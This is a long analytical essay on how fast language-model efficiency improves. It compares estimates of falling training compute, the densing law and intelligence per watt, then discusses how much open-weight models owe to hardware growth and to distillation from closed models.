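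Measuring *k* requires models that share a training recipe and differ only in compute. Three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average *k* is 0.168. On the paper's scale, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. By this estimate, ten times as much training compute adds about 9 ECI points.

With *k* fixed, Ho and colleagues worked out *b* for each model that set a capability record. They left out distilled models, whose training compute doesn't include the compute behind the larger model they learned from. Among the rest, *b* rose by 0.297 units a year, or about 7 ECI points. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score is therefore:

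exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on *k*, which varies between the three families:

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7–50) |

A low *k* raises the estimate in two ways. If extra compute helps little, better recipes must account for more of the progress, and matching each unit of that progress would take more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without that result, the estimate would be four- or fivefold.

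Other reasonable methods give results from about 3-fold to 20-fold. Estimating *k* from every model with known training compute lowers the result to 2.7-fold. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so this method counts some of the recipes' gains as gains from compute. A regression that estimates both effects together gives 20-fold, but the same correlation makes the effects hard to separate. All these estimates assume that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

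### Catching up with an earlier score

In late 2025, an independent analyst measured the fall in compute more directly, using an older version of the Intelligence Index. For each of a series of scores five points apart, the analyst found the first model to reach it, then every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through the logarithms of those compute figures gives the yearly fall. These are some of the results:

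| Score to reach | Period | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 40 | January – September 2025 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | February – September 2025 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 55 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 11-fold |

The median across all the scores is 16-fold a year. The analyst also calculated an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data, and got 57-fold, which is the source of the headline figure of 60. Without the 30,000-fold result, which comes from only seven months of data, the average falls to about 25-fold with the other weights unchanged, while the median barely changes. After considering other research, the analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

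Rates of improvement measured over short periods can be absurdly high. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less estimated compute. xAI had probably used an unusually large amount of compute, since algorithms did not improve that much in a week.

Ho and colleagues checked their results with a similar direct method and got estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. They trust this method less than their main one and give a similar example: GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

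### The dispute over the catch-up figure

One critic argued that the 60-fold result came mainly from models that used compute inefficiently, such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which made later models look efficient by comparison. When the analyst removed those two models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but pointed out that two models had changed the average by a large amount.

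Another objection was that some of the lines may begin with estimates rather than measured scores. Artificial Analysis marks some older scores on its website as estimates, pending a proper test, but the data the analyst downloaded did not clearly label them. The analyst replied that using only models from July 2024 onwards, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested itself, gives a median of 17-fold and an average of 71-fold. The unlabelled estimates therefore don't seem to explain the high result.

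Errors in the compute data may be a bigger problem. The method picks the model with the lowest estimated compute at each stage, so it also picks models with underestimated compute. Before the analyst corrected several such errors, the result was about 200-fold.

The critic also objected that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference. The analysis counts only training compute, yet it uses each model's score at its highest reasoning effort.

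As a check, the analyst compared two Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outscored it with about an eleventh of the training compute. But the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, while the older one wrote 8.5 million. At typical hosting prices, the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one.

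The newer model still needed less arithmetic to take the tests. It uses only 3 billion parameters per token, against 72 billion for the older model, and its total arithmetic was roughly a third as large, not counting the work of looking back over longer texts. It also took less compute to train, but users paid more for its answers. The higher bill may partly reflect how hosts set prices, since they charged more per token for the newer model even though it does far less arithmetic per token.

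The analyst and the critic ended up disagreeing less in their predictions than in their arguments. The analyst predicted that the compute needed to reach 65 points would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted that it would fall about 13-fold. The critic expected some of that fall to come from reasoning and tuning for benchmarks, so did not count all of it as algorithmic progress. Later changes to the index make both predictions hard to check.

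### Why the two figures differ

Suppose a developer sets a record of 130 ECI points with 10²⁵ operations. A year later, a competitor reaches 130 with a twentieth of that compute, so the catch-up rate is 20-fold. In the same year, the record rises to 143.5 with five times the original compute. At the estimated 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, the old recipe would have needed about 30 times the original compute to reach 143.5, so the efficiency gain at the frontier is about sixfold.

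The frontier figure always depends on extrapolation, because nobody trains a model with the old recipe at 30 times the compute. The catch-up figure comes from real models, but their developers could train on the first model's outputs, copy its published methods, and be confident that the score was possible. The analyst deliberately included distilled models for this reason, while Ho and colleagues excluded them from their main estimate.

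The catch-up figure is the relevant one for estimating when a small developer could afford to reproduce a dangerous capability. Using it to predict how fast new capabilities will appear would be a mistake, because the first developer to reach a score has no earlier model at that level to learn from.

### The densing law

Training compute matters to developers, but users need enough memory to hold the finished model. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures how much capability developers fit into each parameter. A model's effective parameters are the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score. Dividing that number by the model's actual parameters gives its capability density. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that matches the score of a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

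Xiao and colleagues calculate effective parameters in three steps:

1. They train six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They then measure each model's loss on the test answers, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The results fit the formula loss = *aN*^(−*α*) + *bD*^(−*β*), where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the fit determines the other four values.
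2. Models this small mostly guess on the tests, so their scores say little about how loss affects performance. Xiao and colleagues therefore use larger models, from half a billion to tens of billions of parameters, to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score.
3. For any other model, they work backwards from its score to a loss, and from that loss to a number of parameters, assuming that the reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

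They measured the density of 29 open base models, which developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions, using five common benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the record densities rises by 0.0073 a day, so density doubles every ln(2) / 0.0073 = 95 days.

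Xiao and colleagues later published a journal version that covers 51 models and runs to April 2025. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives that version's doubling time as 3.5 months. At that rate, the model size needed for a given score falls about 10.8-fold a year.

The formula becomes unreliable for very good models, because small errors in a high score can cause large errors in density. In the first step, more parameters can reduce only the first part of the loss, *aN*^(−*α*). The second part depends on the amount of training data, which is fixed at a trillion tokens. If a newer model's loss is close to that second part, the reference model would need an enormous number of parameters to match it. If *α* were 1/3, for example, halving the difference between the loss and the second part would multiply the effective parameters by eight.

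A denser model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to more and better training data. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model with half the parameters and ten times the tokens takes about five times as much compute.

### Testing the law on later models

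The two Qwen models provide a rough test of the law because their base versions perform about equally well. Total parameters fell 2.4-fold in seven and a half months, from 72 billion to 30 billion, while the law predicts a 4.4-fold fall. The number of parameters used for each token fell 24-fold, far more than the law predicts. Most models in the original study were dense, so the two counts rarely differed. For a user with limited memory, the total matters, and by that measure this pair improved at a little over half the law's pace.

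Other pairs give much faster rates. In July 2024, Llama 3.1-405B was the first model in the catch-up analysis to reach 25 points. A year later, LG's EXAONE 4.0 reached the same score with 1.2 billion parameters, about 340 times fewer. But Xiao and colleagues had already noted that Llama 3.1-405B was strong but had a low density for its time, and EXAONE can reason at length before it answers. The law describes the densest model at each date, so neither pair tests it strictly.

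The price of open-weight models has also fallen more slowly than the law might suggest. If the best-value models became 10.8 times smaller each year for the same score, the cost of running them should have fallen about as fast. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 4.6-fold a year, including the effect of better chips. Longer reasoning may explain part of the difference, since their measure counts every token. They also used harder benchmarks than Xiao and colleagues did.

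Bojie Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the law cannot hold for factual knowledge. A model can learn a general method for solving equations and use it on many problems, but it can't work out the year a particular university opened, so it has to store that fact. Earlier research suggests that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

To test this, Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, with the help of an AI agent. The easiest ask for facts such as the capital of Portugal, and some of the hardest ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Among 100 open-weight models, accuracy rose with size but hardly improved with release date. If the densing law held for these questions, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It actually rose by 0.13 points a month, with a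 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

Benjamin and Lawrence re-examined an earlier version of this work in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found serious faults. They flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, and the scoring did not follow the paper's stated rule. Correcting these problems lowered Bojie Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. However, every check they tried, including separate adjustments for each developer, still showed no improvement over time.

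They also point out that this result does not refute the densing law in general, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover the recall of rare facts. At a fixed size, models have improved a lot on tests of coding and general knowledge. Benjamin and Lawrence call the original densing-law paper "very suspect" but give no reasons, so the remark is weak evidence against it.

A small new model can therefore match a large old one on many tests while storing fewer facts. This fits Qwen3.8 27B's weaker results on factual questions.

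Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models, and that some developers may have trained on the test questions. They also warn that counting parameters will become less useful as models reason for longer, and suggest measuring the arithmetic per answer instead.

### Intelligence per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's accuracy by the average power the chip draws while answering. It covers more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters, tested on both local and data-centre chips. The test set of about a million questions combines 500,000 real chat messages, 500,000 reasoning problems and questions from two standard benchmarks. A chat answer counts as correct if an AI judge rates it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model.

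To measure progress, they paired a leading local model with a local chip for each year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Correct answers | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |
| Implied average power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

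Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. The model factor matches the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%, and the chip factor matches the fall in power from 293 to 171 watts. The model factor is therefore a ratio of scores and has the same weakness as the laptop's doubling time.

The comparison may exaggerate both factors. The paper lists the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but for Mixtral it gives the name of the untuned base model. If Saad-Falcon and colleagues did test the base model, it would have done badly on chat messages for reasons unrelated to its underlying ability. The chip used for 2023 was also old. Nvidia's data sheet for the Quadro dates from March 2019, and the one for its Ada successor from February 2023. The gain from chips therefore covers more than five years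 of hardware development rather than two.

The balance between models and chips reverses when the measure is energy, which is power multiplied by time, because the newer chips also finish sooner. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from chips. But some of the added speed probably comes from the models. Mixtral uses about 12.9 billion parameters per token and gpt-oss-120B only 5.1 billion, so the newer model reads less data for each token. If the factor for models reflects only accuracy, the effect of this reduction is counted in the factor for chips. The paper gives the period as two years in the main text but 16 months in a caption.

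Accuracy tripled over the period, so none of these figures shows how much less energy a fixed score needs. The study does include two models with similar scores: Qwen3-4B, which answers 49.6% of the questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B, which came out nine months earlier and has twice as many parameters. On the same chip, Qwen3-4B should need roughly half the energy per token, but it would lose that advantage if it wrote twice as many tokens.

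How people use a chip can affect energy efficiency more than several years of progress. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one question at a time, as a laptop user would. When they ran 64 at once on data-centre chips, accuracy per joule was 11 to 20 times as high. Running the same models one question at a time, Nvidia's B200 achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of Apple's M4 Max.

### Beside the matching hardware rates

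Each of these measures should be compared with a different hardware rate. For training compute, the rate is how many operations a dollar buys. Xiao and colleagues also compare density with computing power per dollar, which they expected to double every 2.1 years. But a model's size mainly determines how much memory it needs, so memory capacity is the better match. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the memory of local AI chips grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, or 1.45-fold a year. Much of that growth came from one design change, when Apple and others let the graphics processor use the computer's main memory. The largest MacBook Pro gained no memory between late 2023 and early 2026.

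The table converts the results to yearly factors, using two years for the energy study.

| What improves | Yearly factor | Matching hardware measure | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a given score, at the frontier | 6 (1–50) | operations per dollar | 1.49 |
| Training compute for a given score, when catching up | 16 (median) to 57 (average) | operations per dollar | 1.49 |
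| Parameters for a given score on common benchmarks | 10.8 | memory of local chips | 1.45 |
| Parameters for a given score on obscure facts | 1.3 (0.9–1.8) | memory of local chips | 1.45 |
| Accuracy per watt, from models | 1.8 | accuracy per watt, from chips | 1.3 |
| Accuracy per joule, from models | 1.8 | accuracy per joule, from chips | 2.4 |

Models have improved much faster than the matching hardware in the training compute they need and in the size they need on common benchmarks, although the widest interval for training compute includes no improvement. For obscure facts, the central estimate of the improvement in size is slightly below the growth in memory. The energy results are the weakest evidence, because the score was not fixed and it is uncertain how much of the gain came from models and how much from chips. For comparison, the most efficient AI chips improve about 1.4-fold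 a year in computation per watt.

Multiplying the models' compute, size and energy factors together would count some of the same progress twice. If a better training recipe lets a developer reach a score with half the parameters and the same amount of data, it also halves the training compute and reduces the energy used per token.

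## How much of the gain depends on training hardware and closed models

Open-weight models' ECI scores rose about 14 points a year between July 2023 and January 2026. By a rough calculation, larger training runs directly contributed about 3 of those points, general improvement in methods about 7, and catching up with closed models about 4. Open models would therefore probably have kept improving if chips had stopped improving, though more slowly. The calculation doesn't show how much the better methods relied on a growing supply of chips.

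### Training compute of the leading open models

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many open-weight record-holders:

| Model | Date | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 0.81 | 113 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 | 123 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 38 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 | 140 |
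| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

From Llama 2-70B to Kimi K2.5, training compute grew 7.2-fold in two and a half years, or 2.2-fold a year. That is well below the fivefold a year that Epoch AI estimates for frontier models.

Training compute grew very unevenly. Llama 3.1-405B used 6.6 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 but scored 19 points lower. Counting from Llama 3-70B, compute shrank by about 16% a year. A line through the ten record-setting models with compute estimates rises 1.7-fold a year, but the points scatter so widely that they are also consistent with no growth.

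Llama 3.1-405B used so much because it is a dense model. Training compute is roughly:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens of text, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on a similar amount, 14.8 trillion. But Llama 3.1-405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion. The difference in active parameters accounts for nearly all of the elevenfold difference in compute.

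Kimi K3 probably took much more compute to train than Kimi K2. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's account of the model. K2 used 32 billion and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With the same amount of data, K3 would have needed about 10 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as K2. A commenter on thezvi's article notes that compute rises with the square of active parameters when a developer increases data in proportion. In that case, K3 would have needed about 32 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as Llama 3.1-405B. Based on these two estimates, training compute has grown 2.3- to 3.4-fold a year since Llama 2-70B.

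Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that changes to the architecture, data and training improved the model's "scaling efficiency" about 2.5-fold over K2. If compute grew 3- to 10-fold, it contributed more than efficiency did. By the scaling estimate used below, the two together should add 8 to 13 ECI points, and K3 scored 11 points above Kimi K2 Thinking. The match is partly luck, since post-training changed too, but it supports thezvi's suspicion that K3 is about as good as expected for its size.

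### What a halt in hardware would have cost

Ho and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training compute adds about 9 ECI points if the training recipe stays the same. The 7.2-fold increase in compute from Llama 2-70B to Kimi K2.5 should therefore have added about 8 of the 35 points gained. The lowest and highest of their three estimates give 6 and 9 points. On this evidence, larger final training runs directly explain between a sixth and just over a quarter of the gain.

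Training compute can account for a much larger share of the gain between models that run on the same machine. Qwen2.5-72B is almost the same size as Llama 2-70B and came out 14 months later. It scored 16 points more, but Alibaba had trained it on nine times as much text, using nearly ten times the compute. The extra compute could explain about 9 of the 16 points. The true figure may be lower, because part of the estimate comes from Llama 2 models that differ in size but not in data, and adding data to a model of fixed size may help less than making the model larger. Even so, much of the improvement a laptop owner got by switching models came from Alibaba's extra training compute.

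AI chips' performance per dollar grew 49% a year. If chips had stopped improving in 2023 and developers had still spent as much on training as they did, the compute of open models would have grown about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. The direct loss would have been about 1.6 ECI points a year, which developers could have avoided by increasing their budgets faster.

Most of the growth in training compute at the frontier also comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year while compute rises fivefold, which implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

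A freeze in the world's total stock of chips would be more serious, because developers could not all expand at once. They could still train for longer, but they have already used much of the room to do so. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs had supplied about a third of compute growth since 2018. It expects that runs longer than nine months will not be worthwhile, and on the trend it found, runs would reach that length around 2027. Without larger or longer final runs, open models would have lost the full 3 points of improvement a year, plus whatever they gained from growth in experiments.

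### More data for every parameter

In 2022, Google DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla to test how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now use far more tokens per parameter to make models cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models was growing 3.1-fold a year and had reached 20 times Chinchilla's in recent models by August 2025.

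The underlying data, also from Epoch AI, show that much of this increase came from using fewer parameters per token:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per parameter in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B (2023) | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B (2024) | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
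| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 15.5 |

Among these models, the amount of training text grew more than sevenfold between Llama 2 and Llama 3 and then hardly changed. The ratio of training text to active parameters kept rising because DeepSeek and Moonshot built mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Counting all its parameters, Kimi K2 was trained on less data per parameter than Chinchilla.

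Small models are being trained on more data per parameter. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model with 3.8 billion active parameters and 10.5 trillion training tokens, or about 2,700 tokens per active parameter. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 0.9 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables and about 5,700 training tokens for each of them. If the ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year from 400 in mid-2025, it would have reached only about 1,600 by autumn 2026.

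This doesn't prove that the trend has sped up, because small models have long had higher ratios. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version already had 286 tokens per parameter in 2023, since Meta trained it on the same 2 trillion tokens as the large version. The slightly bigger dense LLM-jp-4 model has about 1,200, so the ratio grew only about 1.6-fold a year between the two.

### Computing outside the final run

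The compute estimates cover training the model a company releases. They leave out failed runs, smaller trial runs, unreleased models and the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training text generated by other models.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, measured how much this matters. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of each company's final runs from the number of operations and the chips' speed, utilization and rental price, then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

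| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar that Z.ai spent on final runs, it spent about seven on other research computing. MiniMax spent a higher share on final runs, but that figure depends on a rough estimate for one video model. Without its video models, the share is about 12%, which Denain and Wu consider a lower bound. These figures are shares of spending, and experiments may account for a smaller share of computing operations because they tend to leave chips idle more often.

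Leaving out experiments affects the growth rate only if their share of total compute has changed. If open developers' experiments grew as fast as their final runs, total compute also grew about 2.2-fold a year. Reinforcement learning may have made it grow faster. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, so much of the work is generating text, which uses chips inefficiently. Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated computing environments for training and testing Kimi K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Such environments run on ordinary processors, which a count of the model's arithmetic doesn't include.

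A new method can still take little compute to apply once someone has found it. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took only 6% more compute than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, but scored almost 7 points higher. Ordinary scaling would have added about a quarter of a point for that much extra compute. OpenAI had shown four months earlier that reasoning models worked, and had paid for the experiments.

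### Learning from closed models' answers

Distillation originally meant training a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger model gives to every possible next token. Outsiders usually can't see all these probabilities for a closed model, but they can collect its written answers and train on them, which people now also call distillation.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, through millions of exchanges. Anthropic says MiniMax alone collected over 13 million. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that these 13 million exchanges could amount to 100 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the text in a typical pre-training run, but DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models.

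Other signs of distillation are weaker. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could mean that Z.ai trained it on Claude's answers, or just that the web now contains many of them.

The R1 experiment gives the clearest view of what distillation can do, although the teacher in this case was itself open. DeepSeek trained Qwen models of several sizes on R1's answers:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
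|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH, an older set of competition problems, but scored less than half as high as R1 on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A developer who cares about one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one who wants a good general model.

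Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the training needed to reach a given level of general ability severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. A three- to fivefold saving would be equivalent to about 4 to 6 ECI points, or four to five months of progress at the frontier. Without distillation, open models might lag behind closed models by about twice as long.

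People in the industry disagree about how much of the Chinese models' success comes from distilling American models. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply this way. K3 had topped one of Arena's coding leaderboards, ahead of the closed models that could have been its teachers. Moonshot also trained nine specialised teacher models and distilled them into K3. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Moonshot could have used closed models' answers earlier in the process, and one leaderboard covers only a narrow set of tasks.

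*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, takes a middle position. It argues that Chinese developers' researchers, computing and strong base models all matter, but that distillation cheaply closes the last and most expensive part of the gap. That fits the researcher Nathan Lambert's remark, which Epoch AI cites, that a strong reasoning model also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

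Access to a good teacher model isn't enough. OpenAI could train gpt-oss-120b on the outputs of any of its closed models and used about as much compute as Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, but gpt-oss-120b scored 5 points lower. This is only one comparison, and it is imperfect because gpt-oss-120b has half as many parameters and OpenAI had little reason to release a strong rival to its own products.

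Comparing open models with the frontier gives a less direct estimate of the overall benefit from closed models. Excluding the 3 points a year from larger final runs, open models gained about 11 points a year from better recipes, while Ho and colleagues found a gain of about 7 at the frontier. The difference of about 4 points is a rough measure of catching up, which includes distillation, copied methods and any extra tuning to benchmarks. Open developers needed about 15 times less compute each year for the same score, close to the median of 16 that the independent analyst found for catching up. All these figures depend on the same uncertain estimate of how much extra compute raises scores.

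Open models cannot gain 4 points a year from catching up forever, because distillation can't move a model much beyond the models it learns from. If closed developers stopped improving their models, or stopped selling access to the best ones, open developers would soon have nothing new to copy, even if their own supply of chips kept growing.

### Whether better methods need more chips

Epoch AI argues that developers still need hardware to improve algorithms, because finding better ones takes experiments. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so developers have to test it at scale. Some improvements also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Google developed the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Both companies had far more compute than most of their rivals. In 2025, Anthropic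 spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

If followers could skip most experiments, they would probably spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs than leading companies do. MiniMax seems to, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

The counterargument is that a shortage of chips makes developers more inventive. A company with few chips has more reason to try a risky idea that might save computing, while a failed experiment in a very large run is expensive. DeepSeek developed a way to compress the memory that a model needs for long texts, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing. Moonshot then used DeepSeek's compression method in K3 and refined its way of spreading work among experts. Because open developers publish such methods, each can benefit from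 the others' experiments. But closed developers can read the same papers, so publishing does more to help open models outpace hardware than to help them compete with closed models.

K3 became the main example in this dispute. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek* how the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful training chips to China since October 2022. About a week before K3 came out, SemiAnalysis called Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder reports that Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, saw the success of Moonshot's team of about 300 as a challenge to the belief that computing power determines capability.

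K3 is weak evidence for that challenge. It had more parameters than any earlier open model and probably took several times as much compute as K2, so Moonshot made progress partly by using more hardware. Moonshot argues in its technical report that open developers had relied too heavily on post-training while their models stayed near a trillion parameters, and that the gap to closed models would widen unless they scaled up pre-training too. K3 still trailed the best closed models.

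It is also unclear how few chips Moonshot had. In an article on K3's release, Tom's Hardware infers from the company's disclosures that it used Nvidia chips made for export to China and chips from an unnamed supplier. Axios reports extensive smuggling of restricted chips to Chinese companies in general. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert writes that Chinese developers can put a larger share of their computing into training because AI use took off later in China. They may therefore have more computing available for research than their total supply suggests.

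Better software sometimes replaces hardware directly. In a Moonshot test, K3 rewrote the code for a core calculation in DeepSeek's models so that the same chip finished in 45% of the original time. An early version of K3 also did most of this kind of work for its own developers. But running AI models as researchers also takes chips, so companies with more chips can run more of these models. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged this advantage noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

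If the stock of chips stopped growing, developers could still run as many experiments each year as before. Progress in methods would slow only if new ideas became harder to find or needed larger and larger experiments. The available data can't separate these possibilities, because compute for experiments and the quality of methods have grown together throughout the period.

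## What a single index does not show

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single score is a fair guide to how good a model is overall. It is less useful for judging which of two similar models suits a particular job, how long an answer takes, or whether the work is usable without corrections. The gap between open-weight and closed models varies greatly from test to test. On a November 2026 test of editing neural networks, the best closed model scored 51 and the best open-weight model scored 7.5.

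### Why one number works fairly well

In January 2026, Epoch AI checked whether different benchmarks rank models in a similar order. It used 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair:

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

*n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Suppose two benchmarks share five models, and the model ranked third on the first benchmark ranks first on the second, moving the top two down one place each. The squared differences add up to 6, and the correlation is 0.7.

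The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. When Epoch AI grouped the benchmarks by subject, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, the median was 0.79 within a subject and 0.68 between subjects. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. The ECI had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, partly because Epoch AI calculates the ECI from them. Its correlation with one benchmark was only 0.46.

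Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, and this effect can be large. For example, two benchmarks might share ten models, five from 2023 and five from 2025, and both rank every newer model above every older one. Even if their rankings within each group are unrelated, the expected correlation is 0.76, higher than Epoch AI's median. The correlations are therefore good evidence that benchmarks agree about progress over several years, but much weaker evidence that they agree about this year's models.

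Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns that a single score misses. It uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum accounts for about half of it and gives similar positive weights to all the main benchmarks, much as a general capability score would.

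The second sum is barely distinguishable from noise. It gives positive weights to agent tasks and negative weights to video questions and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models. Epoch AI had to fill in missing results using those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

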